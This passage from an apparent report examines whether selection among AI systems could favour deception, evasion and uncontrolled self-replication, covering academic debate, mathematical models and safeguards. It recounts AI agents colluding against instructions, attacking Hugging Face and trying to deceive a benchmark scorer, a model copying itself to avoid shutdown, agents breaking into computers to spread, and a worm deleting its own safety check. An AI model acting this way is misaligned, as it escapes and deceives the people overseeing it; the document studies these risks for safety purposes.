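| Trading algorithms | Yes, through prices | Profitable trades | Code that people copy | No, firms decide |
| Self-propagating prompts | Not shown | Assistants that can read them | The text, often unchanged | Yes |
| Chatbot personas | Sometimes, through users | Users' time | Possibly the seeds | Not measured |
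| Moltbook agents | Yes | Attention and votes | Possibly text, not agents | No, owners decide |
| ExploitGym agents | Yes | The message board | Conventions, not agents | Not for agents, perhaps for conventions |

The trading algorithms and the two agent populations are ecologies only in a loose sense. A stricter definition requires populations to affect one another's numbers, but here people control the numbers almost entirely. No population in the table feeds on another to reproduce, so Volterra's principle about predators and prey gives no reason to expect that a general purge would backfire. Text is the part of these systems most likely to evolve, because agents can copy and alter it without anyone's approval.

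### Bad outcomes from acceptable agents

Interacting agents can cause trouble without evolving. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in one another's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even if each one faithfully serves its owner. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as pricing programs might do when they are supposed to compete.

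The ExploitGym agents showed two of these, collusion and miscoordination. Their cooperation counts as collusion because OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. To protect shared files, they developed rules that let an agent veto another's plans or tell it to wait, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky step before going ahead. Another found that something it was about to run had been changed even though it had asked others to wait. Ordinary use of a shared system can also do harm when enough agents do it. On 4 July, before the main incident, agents sent so many requests that they caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service.

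Small error rates can also add up. If 20 agents work on a task in turn and each has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious error, about 18 per cent of the finished work will contain at least one. Adding agents to check the work helps only if they make different mistakes. If three checkers each miss 5 per cent of errors, they will all miss the same error about once in 8,000 cases if they are independent, but once in 20 if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures among the risks of using many similar agents.

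A shared mistake of this kind drove much of the Hugging Face incident. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers ExploitGym required without solving the tasks. According to METR, they could have submitted these answers and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, yet the agents spent days trying to deceive it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack around its peak, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason. The additional agents contributed labour but did not correct the mistaken assumption.

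Researchers have begun to look for joint failures. Case studies by Hammond and colleagues cover agents that fail to coordinate while driving, falsehoods that spread as AI systems pass information along, and unprompted attacks on agents assigned to oversee others. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of cooperating agents for collusion. Most testing still examines one system at a time. That would have missed much of what happened in July, because a single ExploitGym agent could have tried to cheat but could not have recruited another agent to risk failure on its behalf.

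## Would natural selection among AI systems favour traits that harm people?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused harm without having evolved. Some researchers expect evolution to make such behaviour more common, because AI systems that protect their own survival would leave more copies than systems that defer to people. Others reply that people choose which systems to copy, and mostly choose obedient ones. Both sides fear uncontrolled evolution, but they disagree about how close it is and whether evolution under human control could also produce dangerous systems.

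### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known case for worry. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother then mates again sooner.

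The first premise rests on AI systems meeting the three conditions for evolution. They will vary, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers adapt existing models and reuse data, designs and training methods. This resemblance is enough for Hendrycks's argument, which doesn't require any AI to copy itself. Some systems will also spread further than others, because developers imitate what succeeds.

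Web browsers are one of his examples. Internet Explorer fell out of use, Chrome spread, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. The example meets all three conditions, but users ended up with faster and more secure browsers. Meeting the conditions therefore tells us little about whether the result is harmful, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

Hendrycks lists traits that would help an AI spread in almost any job. People adopt an AI that seems useful, even if it isn't. A company is more likely to keep an AI if switching it off would disrupt the business. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so a company using the first may outcompete one using the second. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and countries to use such systems and hand them more decisions.

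Evolution also produces altruism, mostly towards relatives or partners who can return a favour. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich write that he thinks AI systems far more capable than people would have neither reason to be kind to us.

His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, is stronger and can learn other games, but nobody can work out its strategy by reading its code. Language models then acquired unplanned abilities that their developers discovered only after release. At each step, developers traded transparency for performance, which makes selfish behaviour harder to spot but doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

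### Evolution before human-level intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in an April 2026 article in PNAS, are more cautious than Hendrycks in their claims about current AI. Boudry reads them as claiming that current research is bringing AI systems dangerously close to Darwinian evolution, not that they already undergo it. They think AI could meet every condition for evolution before it matches human intelligence, and that meeting those conditions would be the more important milestone. Their example, as reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

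Self-copying AI systems would also need the energy and computing that people use. The centre's summary claims that an efficient replicator will "sooner or later divert resources that are vital to our survival". If each copy drew one kilowatt and the number of copies doubled every month, a single copy would become about a billion in 30 months, drawing as much power as a thousand large power stations produce. This would not require malice, and the article compares it to the way the first photosynthesising bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to older forms of life.

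But the copies could double for 30 months only if they kept finding processors and nobody disconnected them. The article also acknowledges that people still maintain the machines, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Replicators that took the power people need would soon lose the engineers who keep it running. As long as they depend on people, a runaway population could do great damage but would probably collapse before it displaced humanity.

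The third claim is that AI systems could evolve faster than living things. A pianist's children have to learn the piano from the beginning, whereas an AI system could write what it has learned into the weights or instructions that its offspring inherit. It could also copy traits from unrelated systems, which Open Forum compares to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages. A language model could also identify a function it lacks and search for code that supplies it, rather than relying on chance mutation.

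Boudry and Friederich accept that changes in AI are directed and that ideas pass between lineages, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as foresight replaces blind variation, and that borrowing mixes the lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction". The two conclusions are compatible, because foresight can both speed up improvement and make the outcome depend on the aims of whoever has it. That dependence is reassuring while human engineers design the changes, but much less so if AI systems take over the work, a possibility Boudry and Friederich also mention.

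### Breeding for the ability that control depends on

Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI is different because developers select it for cognitive ability, and people control other species through their superior cognitive ability. A more capable system might be better at deceiving its developers or evading their restrictions, even if nobody selected it for that.

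Biologists call this a correlated response to selection. Breeders select for one trait, and another trait that tends to occur with it changes too. The Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives for a simple population, shows when this happens. Let f be the number of offspring an individual leaves, f̄ the average of f, and z any trait. From one generation to the next,

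change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z between parent and offspring,

where the parents that leave more offspring count for more in the last term. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of z tend to leave more offspring. The equation doesn't ask whether anyone was selecting for z.

In the following invented example, a developer copies four systems according to their benchmark scores and never checks how often they evade monitoring. Offspring behave exactly like their parents, so the last term is zero.

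| System | Copies made | Evasion if unrelated to ability | Evasion if it rises with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 4% | 2% |
| C | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| D | 4 | 3% | 6% |
| Average before copying | | 3% | 3% |
| Average after copying | | 3% | 4.25% |

In the unrelated case, the traits are like a cow's milk yield and her skill at opening gates, which have nothing to do with each other. In the related case, evasion rises by more than a third in one generation. The developer could reverse this by not copying system D, which would bring the average down to 2.5 per cent, but only if he could measure evasion. He would also lose his most capable system.

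Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. In the equation's terms, the covariance for chess programs is about zero. But a chess program can only output moves, so it can't use its ability against its operator. We therefore can't infer from this example what the covariance is for agents that write code and run commands.

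*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports a correlated response in language model agents, though in a harmless trait. In the experiment, populations of 20 agents did arithmetic for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents the rules or whether their answers were right, so they couldn't adjust to either.

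Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the populations where errors cost money. Where tokens cost money but errors did not, the agents cut their output from 309 tokens to 160, and their accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Models get more sums right when they write out their working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third set of populations in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy there rose to 67 per cent. That rise could have been chance, but it means that the rewriting step alone doesn't explain the fall in accuracy where tokens cost money.

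The researchers picked arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy depends on output length. The experiment therefore shows that selection on prompts can change a trait nobody is paying for, but it leaves open whether ability and evasion are linked in the same way. The researchers wrote the payment rules and decided that the five most profitable agents would be the parents, although they describe selection as emerging from the market. This makes the experiment closer to the breeder scenario, in which one of the two breeders got the result he wanted.

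### Domestication by many breeders

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. They argue that competition alone doesn't make a population aggressive, because the winners may be whichever individuals people find most useful, and people can select for docility as well as strength. Boudry adds that companies, customers and regulators all want helpful, obedient AI systems, and that developers retrain a model if it appears to deceive people. Deception would then lower a system's chance of leaving successors.

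He mentions that this pressure has made AI systems "sycophantic", which he treats as a sign of thorough domestication. Hendrycks lists the same trait among the dangers. When people reward a model for answers they believe to be true, they also reward it for repeating their mistakes, so it may learn to tell users what they want to hear. Both descriptions fit, because selection by people has made these systems eager to please, which doesn't always serve people's interests.

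Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. They think the situation looks more like an ecology than like animal husbandry, because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and each user selects for something different. A social media platform might keep the versions that hold people's attention, while a criminal might keep those that get past filters.

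Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs without a central programme, often without thinking about it. He also thinks that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards selfishness, just as dog breeders with different tastes produced very different dogs. If criminals breed an AI to attack computers, he argues, the harm comes from their intentions. He compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive.

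His answer about variety works only if the breeders have nothing in common. Dog breeders wanted different coats and sizes, but nearly all kept dogs that didn't bite their owners. AI users may likewise all keep systems that seem useful and are inconvenient to replace, two of the traits on Hendrycks's list. Whether these shared preferences outweigh the differences depends on how people choose AI systems, and none of these authors has data on that.

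Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will go feral at some point, but he expects an arms race rather than human extinction. Parasites rarely kill off their hosts, predators rarely eat all their prey, and viruses often become less lethal. He acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he considers that a contest between one uniquely intelligent species and much less intelligent ones. Feral AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones working for people.

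This is a reasonable argument against extinction as the default outcome, but not against severe harm, since a host species can survive a parasite that kills a large share of its members. It also assumes that the domesticated systems would be as capable as the feral ones and would continue to act in people's interests. The argument about correlated responses casts doubt on the second assumption.

### Does selection have enough to work on?

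Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in 2007 that people see evolution in places where it can do very little. His essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* isn't about AI. Companies compete and some fail, but a new company inherits little from any particular old one, and there have been few generations of them. Designers of self-copying molecular machines could prevent them from evolving by encrypting the building instructions, so that a single copying error would scramble the whole text and no mutant would work.

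Either difficulty could apply to AI. Exact copies of a model's weights resemble the molecular machines, and Hintze found that his tiny models stopped evolving once they copied themselves perfectly. Successive releases of a commercial model are more like companies, because there are few of them and developers change many things at once.

How long a trait takes to spread depends heavily on how often the AI systems reproduce. If a trait starts in 1 per cent of the population, gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring and is always inherited, half the population will have it after about 48 generations. That takes 24 years with two releases a year, or two days with a new generation every hour. If one in ten of the carriers' offspring loses the trait, carriers leave 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 offspring with the trait for each one that other systems leave, so the trait never spreads.

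Hendrycks thinks several generations could pass within minutes once AI systems develop their own successors. Boudry and Friederich object that he doesn't say where the variation would come from, or whether the changes would be small mutations or complete redesigns. A redesign may preserve very little of what selection had favoured. But very strong selection needs few generations to have an effect, even when every copy is a rewrite. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, the average agent at the start lost about 209 units per round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents descended from a single founder by round 25.

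In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes a different objection from the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. Many AI products also combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop. There may be no lasting individual in which a drive for self-preservation could evolve.

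Genes are also only parts of an organism, and Müller and colleagues already count systems as evolvable if their components or learning rules can evolve. A training method that produced models good at flattering their testers could spread from one company to another even if no model competed to survive. Drexler's point is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will acquire animal instincts, but harmful traits could still spread through the components that developers reuse.

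### The exchange in PNAS and its sequel

Boudry summarised his case in a letter to PNAS. Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026 that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, because breeders of complex AI can test only its behaviour, or "phenotype". Such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about ten times daily. The developer can fix most kinds of failure after seeing a few, but he may not get the chance if a single failure lets the system copy itself beyond his reach.

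Boudry agrees that people can probably test only behaviour and that this carries some risk, but he points out that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes or embryos. Dog breeding is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because a breeder who lives with a dog sees nearly all of its behaviour. Ofria's Avida organisms, which were far simpler than dogs, passed a test of behaviour and then behaved differently outside it.

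The reply also says that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by breaking into computers. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April article had still listed full self-replication as something that known agents could not do. The evidence for copying without explicit prompting comes from a test in which Pan and colleagues gave a model an unrelated task. The model found out that people intended to shut it down, and it copied itself first. A successful run shows that this can happen, but not how often. The break-ins took place in experiments by Air and colleagues, whose prompt told the model which computer to attack, so the victim had not authorised the copying but the experimenters had. None of these systems evolved to copy themselves, and the ecosystem scenario would also require their copies to inherit differences.

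They add that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry doesn't think language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know it is deceiving birds, but the genes for the pattern spread because the deception works. A language model in use gains no such reproductive advantage from a false statement. He thinks it only imitates the deceptive people in its training text, as it would imitate a lover if someone asked for a romance.

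That may be true of a single conversation, but not necessarily of what happens between one version of a model and the next. If people prefer a model whose errors are convincing, its developer has a reason to build the successor from the same data and methods. Convincing errors would then become more common for the same reason the moth's false eyes did. Boudry's own observation that developers retrain deceptive models implies that whether a model succeeds at deceiving people affects what later models are like. Whether this makes later models more or less deceptive depends on how often developers notice the deception.

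Müller and colleagues think uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions, a view they take from the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. They think that when the possibilities include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the risks of a technology but ignores the harm of doing without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels and led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He also cites the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots, since COVID caused many more clots than the vaccine. He accepts a narrower rule, which he associates with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, against risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible. But he doubts whether machine learning experts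 are the right people to judge those risks. Predicting whether a system will have goals of its own also takes knowledge of biology and psychology, he argues, though two of the three authors he is answering are evolutionary biologists.

Boudry's examples weigh against broad restrictions on AI, which would deprive people of its benefits. They give little reason to oppose a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because few people would lose anything from it. Boudry supports such a ban.

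The last dispute is about the April article's question of whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas people have controlled the evolution of AI from the start. Müller and colleagues answered that they had drawn the analogy because scientists knew how new animal diseases could reach people and stricter rules could have limited the risk. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes in advance, and he expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble. If he is right, people can't wait until they recognise the dangerous systems, which supports Müller and colleagues' case for acting early.

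### AI systems that design their successors

Most of this debate relies on analogy, but Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, built a mathematical model of AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Because people control the computing power, the model represents the breeder scenario.

Biological models usually assume small, random mutations that later mutations can undo. Harris replaces them with an infinite tree, in which each program branches into the successors it might design and no line ever returns to an earlier program. Write Q(n, m) for the probability that program m designs program n, and f(m) for the computing that people allot to m's successors. If y(m, t) is the amount of program m at step t, then

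y(n, t + 1) = Σ_m Q(n, m) f(m) y(m, t).

People control f but not Q, because a program designs whatever its code leads it to design. A design's long-run success depends on its "lineage exponent", which is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the average fitness of its descendants in each generation. Suppose that design A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while design B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants 2. After one generation, A's line is three times the size of B's. After three generations, A's line is still at 3, while B's has reached 4 and keeps doubling. A developer who judged the two designs by their immediate success would therefore choose A, even though B's line grows larger in the long run.

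Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every program can design only a worse successor, fitness falls forever. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable value if two further conditions hold: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one whose descendants stay just like it. Locked copies prevent later redesigns from losing a good design, though the same perfect copying ended evolution in Hintze's populations.

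High fitness benefits people only to the extent that they have rewarded the right thing. If fitness and human benefit are correlated and the possible harm is limited, benefit settles at the level expected at maximum fitness. Without such a limit, rare disasters can outweigh the benefits. For example, if 999 of 1,000 designs each bring a benefit of 10 and the other causes a loss of a million, the average is a loss of about 990.

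In the model, evolution selects for deception as well as ability if deception adds to a program's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes. For example, an evaluator might give a program 8 units of computing for its real ability and 2 more because it makes its work look better than it is. An honest program of the same ability would receive only 8. The model can be extended to include detection. If evaluators catch a share p of deceivers and give those nothing, a deceiver receives 10(1 − p) units on average, so deception remains an advantage as long as evaluators catch fewer than one in five deceivers.

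Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove one way of cheating, but automatic scorers can also reward programs that skip the work, like the one that scheduled three transactions out of 300. His model leaves out AI systems' ability to communicate with each other and adapt to what people do. Real systems could learn what their evaluators check, and the evaluators would then catch a smaller share of the cheating.

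The model shows that a population can evolve deception without ever going feral. People can have complete control over reproduction and still breed for the wrong trait if they can't tell it from the one they want. The model doesn't show that AI systems will become deceptive, because it assumes that deception brings extra computing.

### Facts, definitions and caution

Whether a market with millions of users counts as natural selection or domestication is mostly a matter of definition. Boudry and Müller would expect the same behaviour from a model that a criminal has bred to evade filters, whichever term they used. The word "selfish" is similarly unclear. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a worker's task is often behaving selfishly, even without intent, but the same could be said of a tractor. The labels matter mainly for policy, because regulators can take action against a breeder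 but not against a blind process.

Other disagreements are factual, and researchers could make progress on them. They could measure whether more capable models evade monitoring more often when given the same tools and instructions, which would give the covariance that Boudry and Müller disagree about. They could also check whether models that mislead their evaluators influence later models more than honest ones do. Nobody in this exchange offers either measurement, so for now the chess programs and the farm animals only illustrate what each side expects.

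The remaining disagreement is about how to act in the meantime. Müller and colleagues want policy to follow the worst outcome that experts think possible, while Boudry wants the benefits of AI weighed against the risks. Better data would reduce this disagreement but not end it, because people who agreed on the probability of a catastrophe could still differ about how much to give up to avoid it.

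## What would keep evolving software under human direction?

Boudry disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution, but he supports the safeguards they propose. These are to control replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection so that it works against deception and loss of control. Each addresses one of the three conditions for evolution. Removing replication or inherited variation would stop evolution, while changing selection would let it continue in a direction that suits people.

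### Controlling who can copy

*Robot Evolution* (2021) describes a form of central control in which robots would reproduce only at one or a few centres, where 3D printers and automated assembly lines would build the offspring. Staff could count the robots, limit daily production, test each new robot before releasing it, and halt evolution by shutting the centres down.

A program can reproduce with only storage and a processor, without the parts and factory that a robot needs. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent to a reproduction centre is the developer's servers. The developer controls reproduction as long as the weights stay on those servers, as they did when Air and colleagues tested the Claude and GPT models.

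Publishing the weights gives this control to everyone who downloads them, and the developer can't take it back. Each copy of an open-weight model runs independently of the others, so defenders have to disable every copy. Removing the weights from public websites would not be enough, because in most of Air and colleagues' successful runs the agent sent the weights directly from one machine to the next.

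Hardware is still an obstacle. The larger Qwen model in those tests ran on two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the smaller model needed one. Rana and Singh propose prohibiting agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. A cloud company could help enforce this by requiring a person to approve each rental, but that would not stop an agent that breaks into computers.

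Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating agents, which would restrict the people who might build or release them. It would not delete published weights, and he expects some systems to get loose anyway, by accident or through malice. A ban could still make releases rarer, giving defenders more time to deal with each one while the population is small.

### Keeping copies identical

If people can't prevent copying, they can try to make it exact. A developer can calculate a short fingerprint from a file and sign it cryptographically. Before running the file, a computer calculates the fingerprint again and doesn't run the file if the two differ. With a 256-bit fingerprint, the chance of a random change going unnoticed is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Biologists have little reason to consider such accuracy, and *The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* describes copying too exact for evolution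 as not a practical issue. Such copying is normal for software. Selection can even favour exact copying, as in Hintze's populations that switched off their own mutations.

The check has to be somewhere the program can't alter it. Guan and colleagues' worm deleted a safety check from its offspring's code. The agents in Air and colleagues' tests often gained full control of a computer, and a program with that control can usually disable any check that runs there as ordinary software.

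Rana and Singh also want every variant of an agent to carry a signature that its developer can revoke. If a variant proves dangerous, the developer revokes the signature and computers stop running it. This would work well on a company's own machines, but not on computers that don't check for signatures.

Freezing a model's weights still leaves other ways for agents to inherit changes. People often change a model by adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or by merging it with another model. Agents also accumulate memories and tools. Freezing all of this would prevent an agent from learning on the job, and that ability is often why people want an agent. Rana and Singh therefore propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. The records would not prevent variation, but they would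 help an investigator find every agent that had inherited a harmful change. Ofria needed similar information to stop his Avida organisms from copying faster.

### Combining barriers

Several weak barriers can be more effective than one strong barrier. Suppose that a program has to get past a signature check, a limit on network traffic and a scanner, and that one copy in a thousand carries a change that defeats any given one of them. If the changes are independent, only one copy in a billion defeats all three. For n copies and k barriers, each of which a share μ of copies can defeat, the expected number of escapes is

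nμᵏ.

Among ten million copies, about 10,000 would get past a single barrier and ten would get past two. With three barriers, the expected number is 0.01, so probably none would escape.

This calculation fails if one change can defeat several barriers. A program that takes full control of a computer could disable the scanner, the traffic limit and the signature check together if all three run on that computer. If 1 per cent of the changes that defeat one barrier also defeat the other two, one copy in 100,000 would escape, 10,000 times as many as before. Running the barriers on separate machines with separate passwords would help keep them independent.

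Making the barriers independent also helps little if a program can defeat them one at a time and benefit from each step. A program that evades only the scanner might leave more copies than its neighbours. Once it has several thousand descendants, one of them will probably carry a change that defeats the next barrier. An alarm at each barrier would give people a chance to remove programs that have defeated only one barrier before they multiply.

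Programs may not need to develop every change themselves. Open Forum compares them with bacteria that pick up resistance genes, which suggests that a line of programs able to defeat one barrier could take code from a line that defeats another. A capable language model could also work on all the barriers deliberately, and agents could share what they learn, as those in the Hugging Face incident did. The formula therefore describes random mutation better than it describes agents that rewrite their own code.

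### Laboratory precautions

Artificial life researchers have usually kept their organisms inside virtual machines like Tierra's, and the programs are written in a language that runs only there. A sandbox lacks this extra protection because it runs ordinary code on a real computer and restricts which files and networks the code can reach. AI agents work by running ordinary commands, so if one gets a copy of itself out of a sandbox, the copy can run on any suitable computer.

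Air and colleagues ran most of their tests in containers, a common type of sandbox, on an isolated network. They did not use containers when they demonstrated a model spreading from Canada to India. The prompt called every victim "target-1", and the researchers configured each computer so that this name pointed to the next prepared machine. They ended the experiment after three copies, but the last copy was working and, by their account, could have attacked further targets.

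*Embodied artificial evolution* (2012), which concerns evolving physical systems, suggests experimenting in secure facilities like those used for dangerous germs. But isolation would defeat the purpose of a robot companion or a medical robot inside the body, so these would need a kill switch. The paper warns that evolution may get around the switch in a way its designers did not foresee. Isolation would also defeat the purpose of many AI agents, which are useful only if they can browse the web and run commands. Rana and Singh want developers to test before release that an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Those conditions should be hard for the agent to recognise as a test, because Ofria's organisms stopped copying only when they were tested.

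### Helping the systems that help people

Lo and Zhao ask when natural selection would favour AI systems that serve people, even if this leaves the systems fewer resources for copying. Their model divides AI into instances, each a fixed amount of computing. Instances that share weights and infrastructure form a lineage. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed one uses all of its resources to make copies. Each lineage passes on a value f, the share of its instances that are aligned.

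In a normal generation, a self-directed instance has m offspring. With probability p, a shock such as a hardware failure instead hits the whole lineage at once. Each instance then has h_A offspring through the lineage's own recovery, plus h_H more if people restore it. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. At s = ½ they do no better than chance.

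| Average offspring | Normal generation | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | m(1 − c) | s·h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed instance | m | (1 − s)h_H + h_A |

The long-run growth rate of a lineage is

I(f) = p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)].

The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single disastrous generation can undo many good ones. In one of the paper's examples, shocks come once in 20 generations on average. Instances double in normal generations (m = 2), but serving people fully reduces that growth factor by 10 per cent. People target perfectly and can keep a lineage at its current size in a shock (h_H = 1), but the AI cannot restore itself. A fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first shock. A fully aligned one loses nothing in the shock but grows only 1.8-fold in normal generations. A half-aligned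 lineage loses half its instances in the shock but grows 1.9-fold in normal generations. After 19 normal generations and one shock, it is about 40 per cent larger than the fully aligned one.

Alignment works here as insurance. The share that gives the fastest growth is

f\* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The ratio p/c compares how often a lineage needs the insurance with what it costs. The middle term is the loss from people restoring self-directed instances by mistake, and the last is the loss from the AI's ability to restore itself. Selection favours some alignment only if targeting accuracy exceeds

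s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p].

The following shares are for a cost of 10 per cent and AI that cannot restore itself:

| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share, shocks once in 20 generations | Aligned share, shocks once in 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 95% | 45% | 15% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |
| 85% | 30% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

When shocks come once in 50 generations, the threshold is about 85.5 per cent. At that frequency, even perfect targeting does not favour any alignment once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it.

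Regular funding works better than rescue. If people also reward instances in normal generations, with the same accuracy, and each reward adds B × m offspring, selection favours full alignment when (2s − 1)B is at least c. At 90 per cent accuracy (s = 0.9) and a cost of 10 per cent (c = 0.1), a reward of 12.5 per cent of normal offspring (B = 0.125) is enough.

Selection can also undermine the arrangement by favouring lineages that put resources into their own recovery instead of serving people. With 95 per cent accuracy, 10 per cent of resources used to serve people and h_H = 1, each unit of those resources yields nine units of restoration. If a unit used for self-repair yields more than nine, the aligned share that selection favours drops to zero at once. A growing AI population can have a similar effect by spreading a fixed amount of human help over more instances.

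People may stop checking, too. Checking takes effort, and if everyone benefits from aligned AI, those who don't check do better than those who do. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a heritable human trait that selection eliminates. This is a strained way to represent people, who can pay inspectors out of taxes, but it shows why voluntary checking might not last.

### Enough alignment for coexistence

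The aligned share that selection favours may be too small for people to survive. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

γ_H + Λ(ν)[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋].

Here γ_H is human growth without AI, β₊ the benefit of aligned activity and β₋ the harm of self-directed activity. The influence of AI, Λ, rises with ν, the size of the AI population relative to the human one, towards a limit Λ_∞. People can keep growing alongside abundant AI only if the aligned share exceeds

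f_req = (β₋ − γ_H/Λ_∞) / (β₊ + β₋).

If AI can outgrow people without their help, both populations grow when the aligned share of AI, f\*, is above the required share, f_req, and people die out when it is below. If benefit and harm are equally strong and AI's influence has no limit, the required share is one half. With shocks once in 50 generations and a 10 per cent penalty, rescue alone cannot support an aligned share above 20 per cent.

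If people needed only 10 per cent, targeting would have to be about 91.5 per cent accurate, even for AI that cannot restore itself. With accuracy between 85.5 and 91.5 per cent, selection would favour some service to people but not enough. In this model, AI that depended entirely on people to restore it still could not wipe them out, because the AI population would collapse in later shocks as people became fewer.

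In one set of simulations, human capacity to restore AI grew with the human population, while the AI could partly restore itself. People needed an aligned share of 32 per cent. In one run, five early shocks slowed the growth of the AI population, which gave the human population time to grow and make alignment worthwhile. In another run with the same settings but only one early shock, AI became abundant too soon and the human population declined towards zero. The outcome favoured people within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 shock sequences. Lo and Zhao chose the settings for illustration and describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, so the 52 per cent does not estimate humanity's chances.

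### Penalties and their aftermath

People could also penalise self-directed systems directly, by denying them computing or deployment. In Lo and Zhao's example, evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of instances, and those they judge self-directed lose a share π of their offspring. An instance that really complies loses 10 per cent of its offspring. One that pretends to comply loses 15 per cent and one that escapes human control loses 20 per cent, but both avoid the penalty.

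Compliance does best only when the penalty, π, is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the penalty is milder, open self-direction does better. Harsher penalties favour pretence, because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant instances by mistake but never catch pretenders. By the same formula, if evaluators misjudged only 5 per cent of instances, compliance would beat pretence even at the maximum penalty. In this example, more accurate evaluation helps more than harsher punishment.

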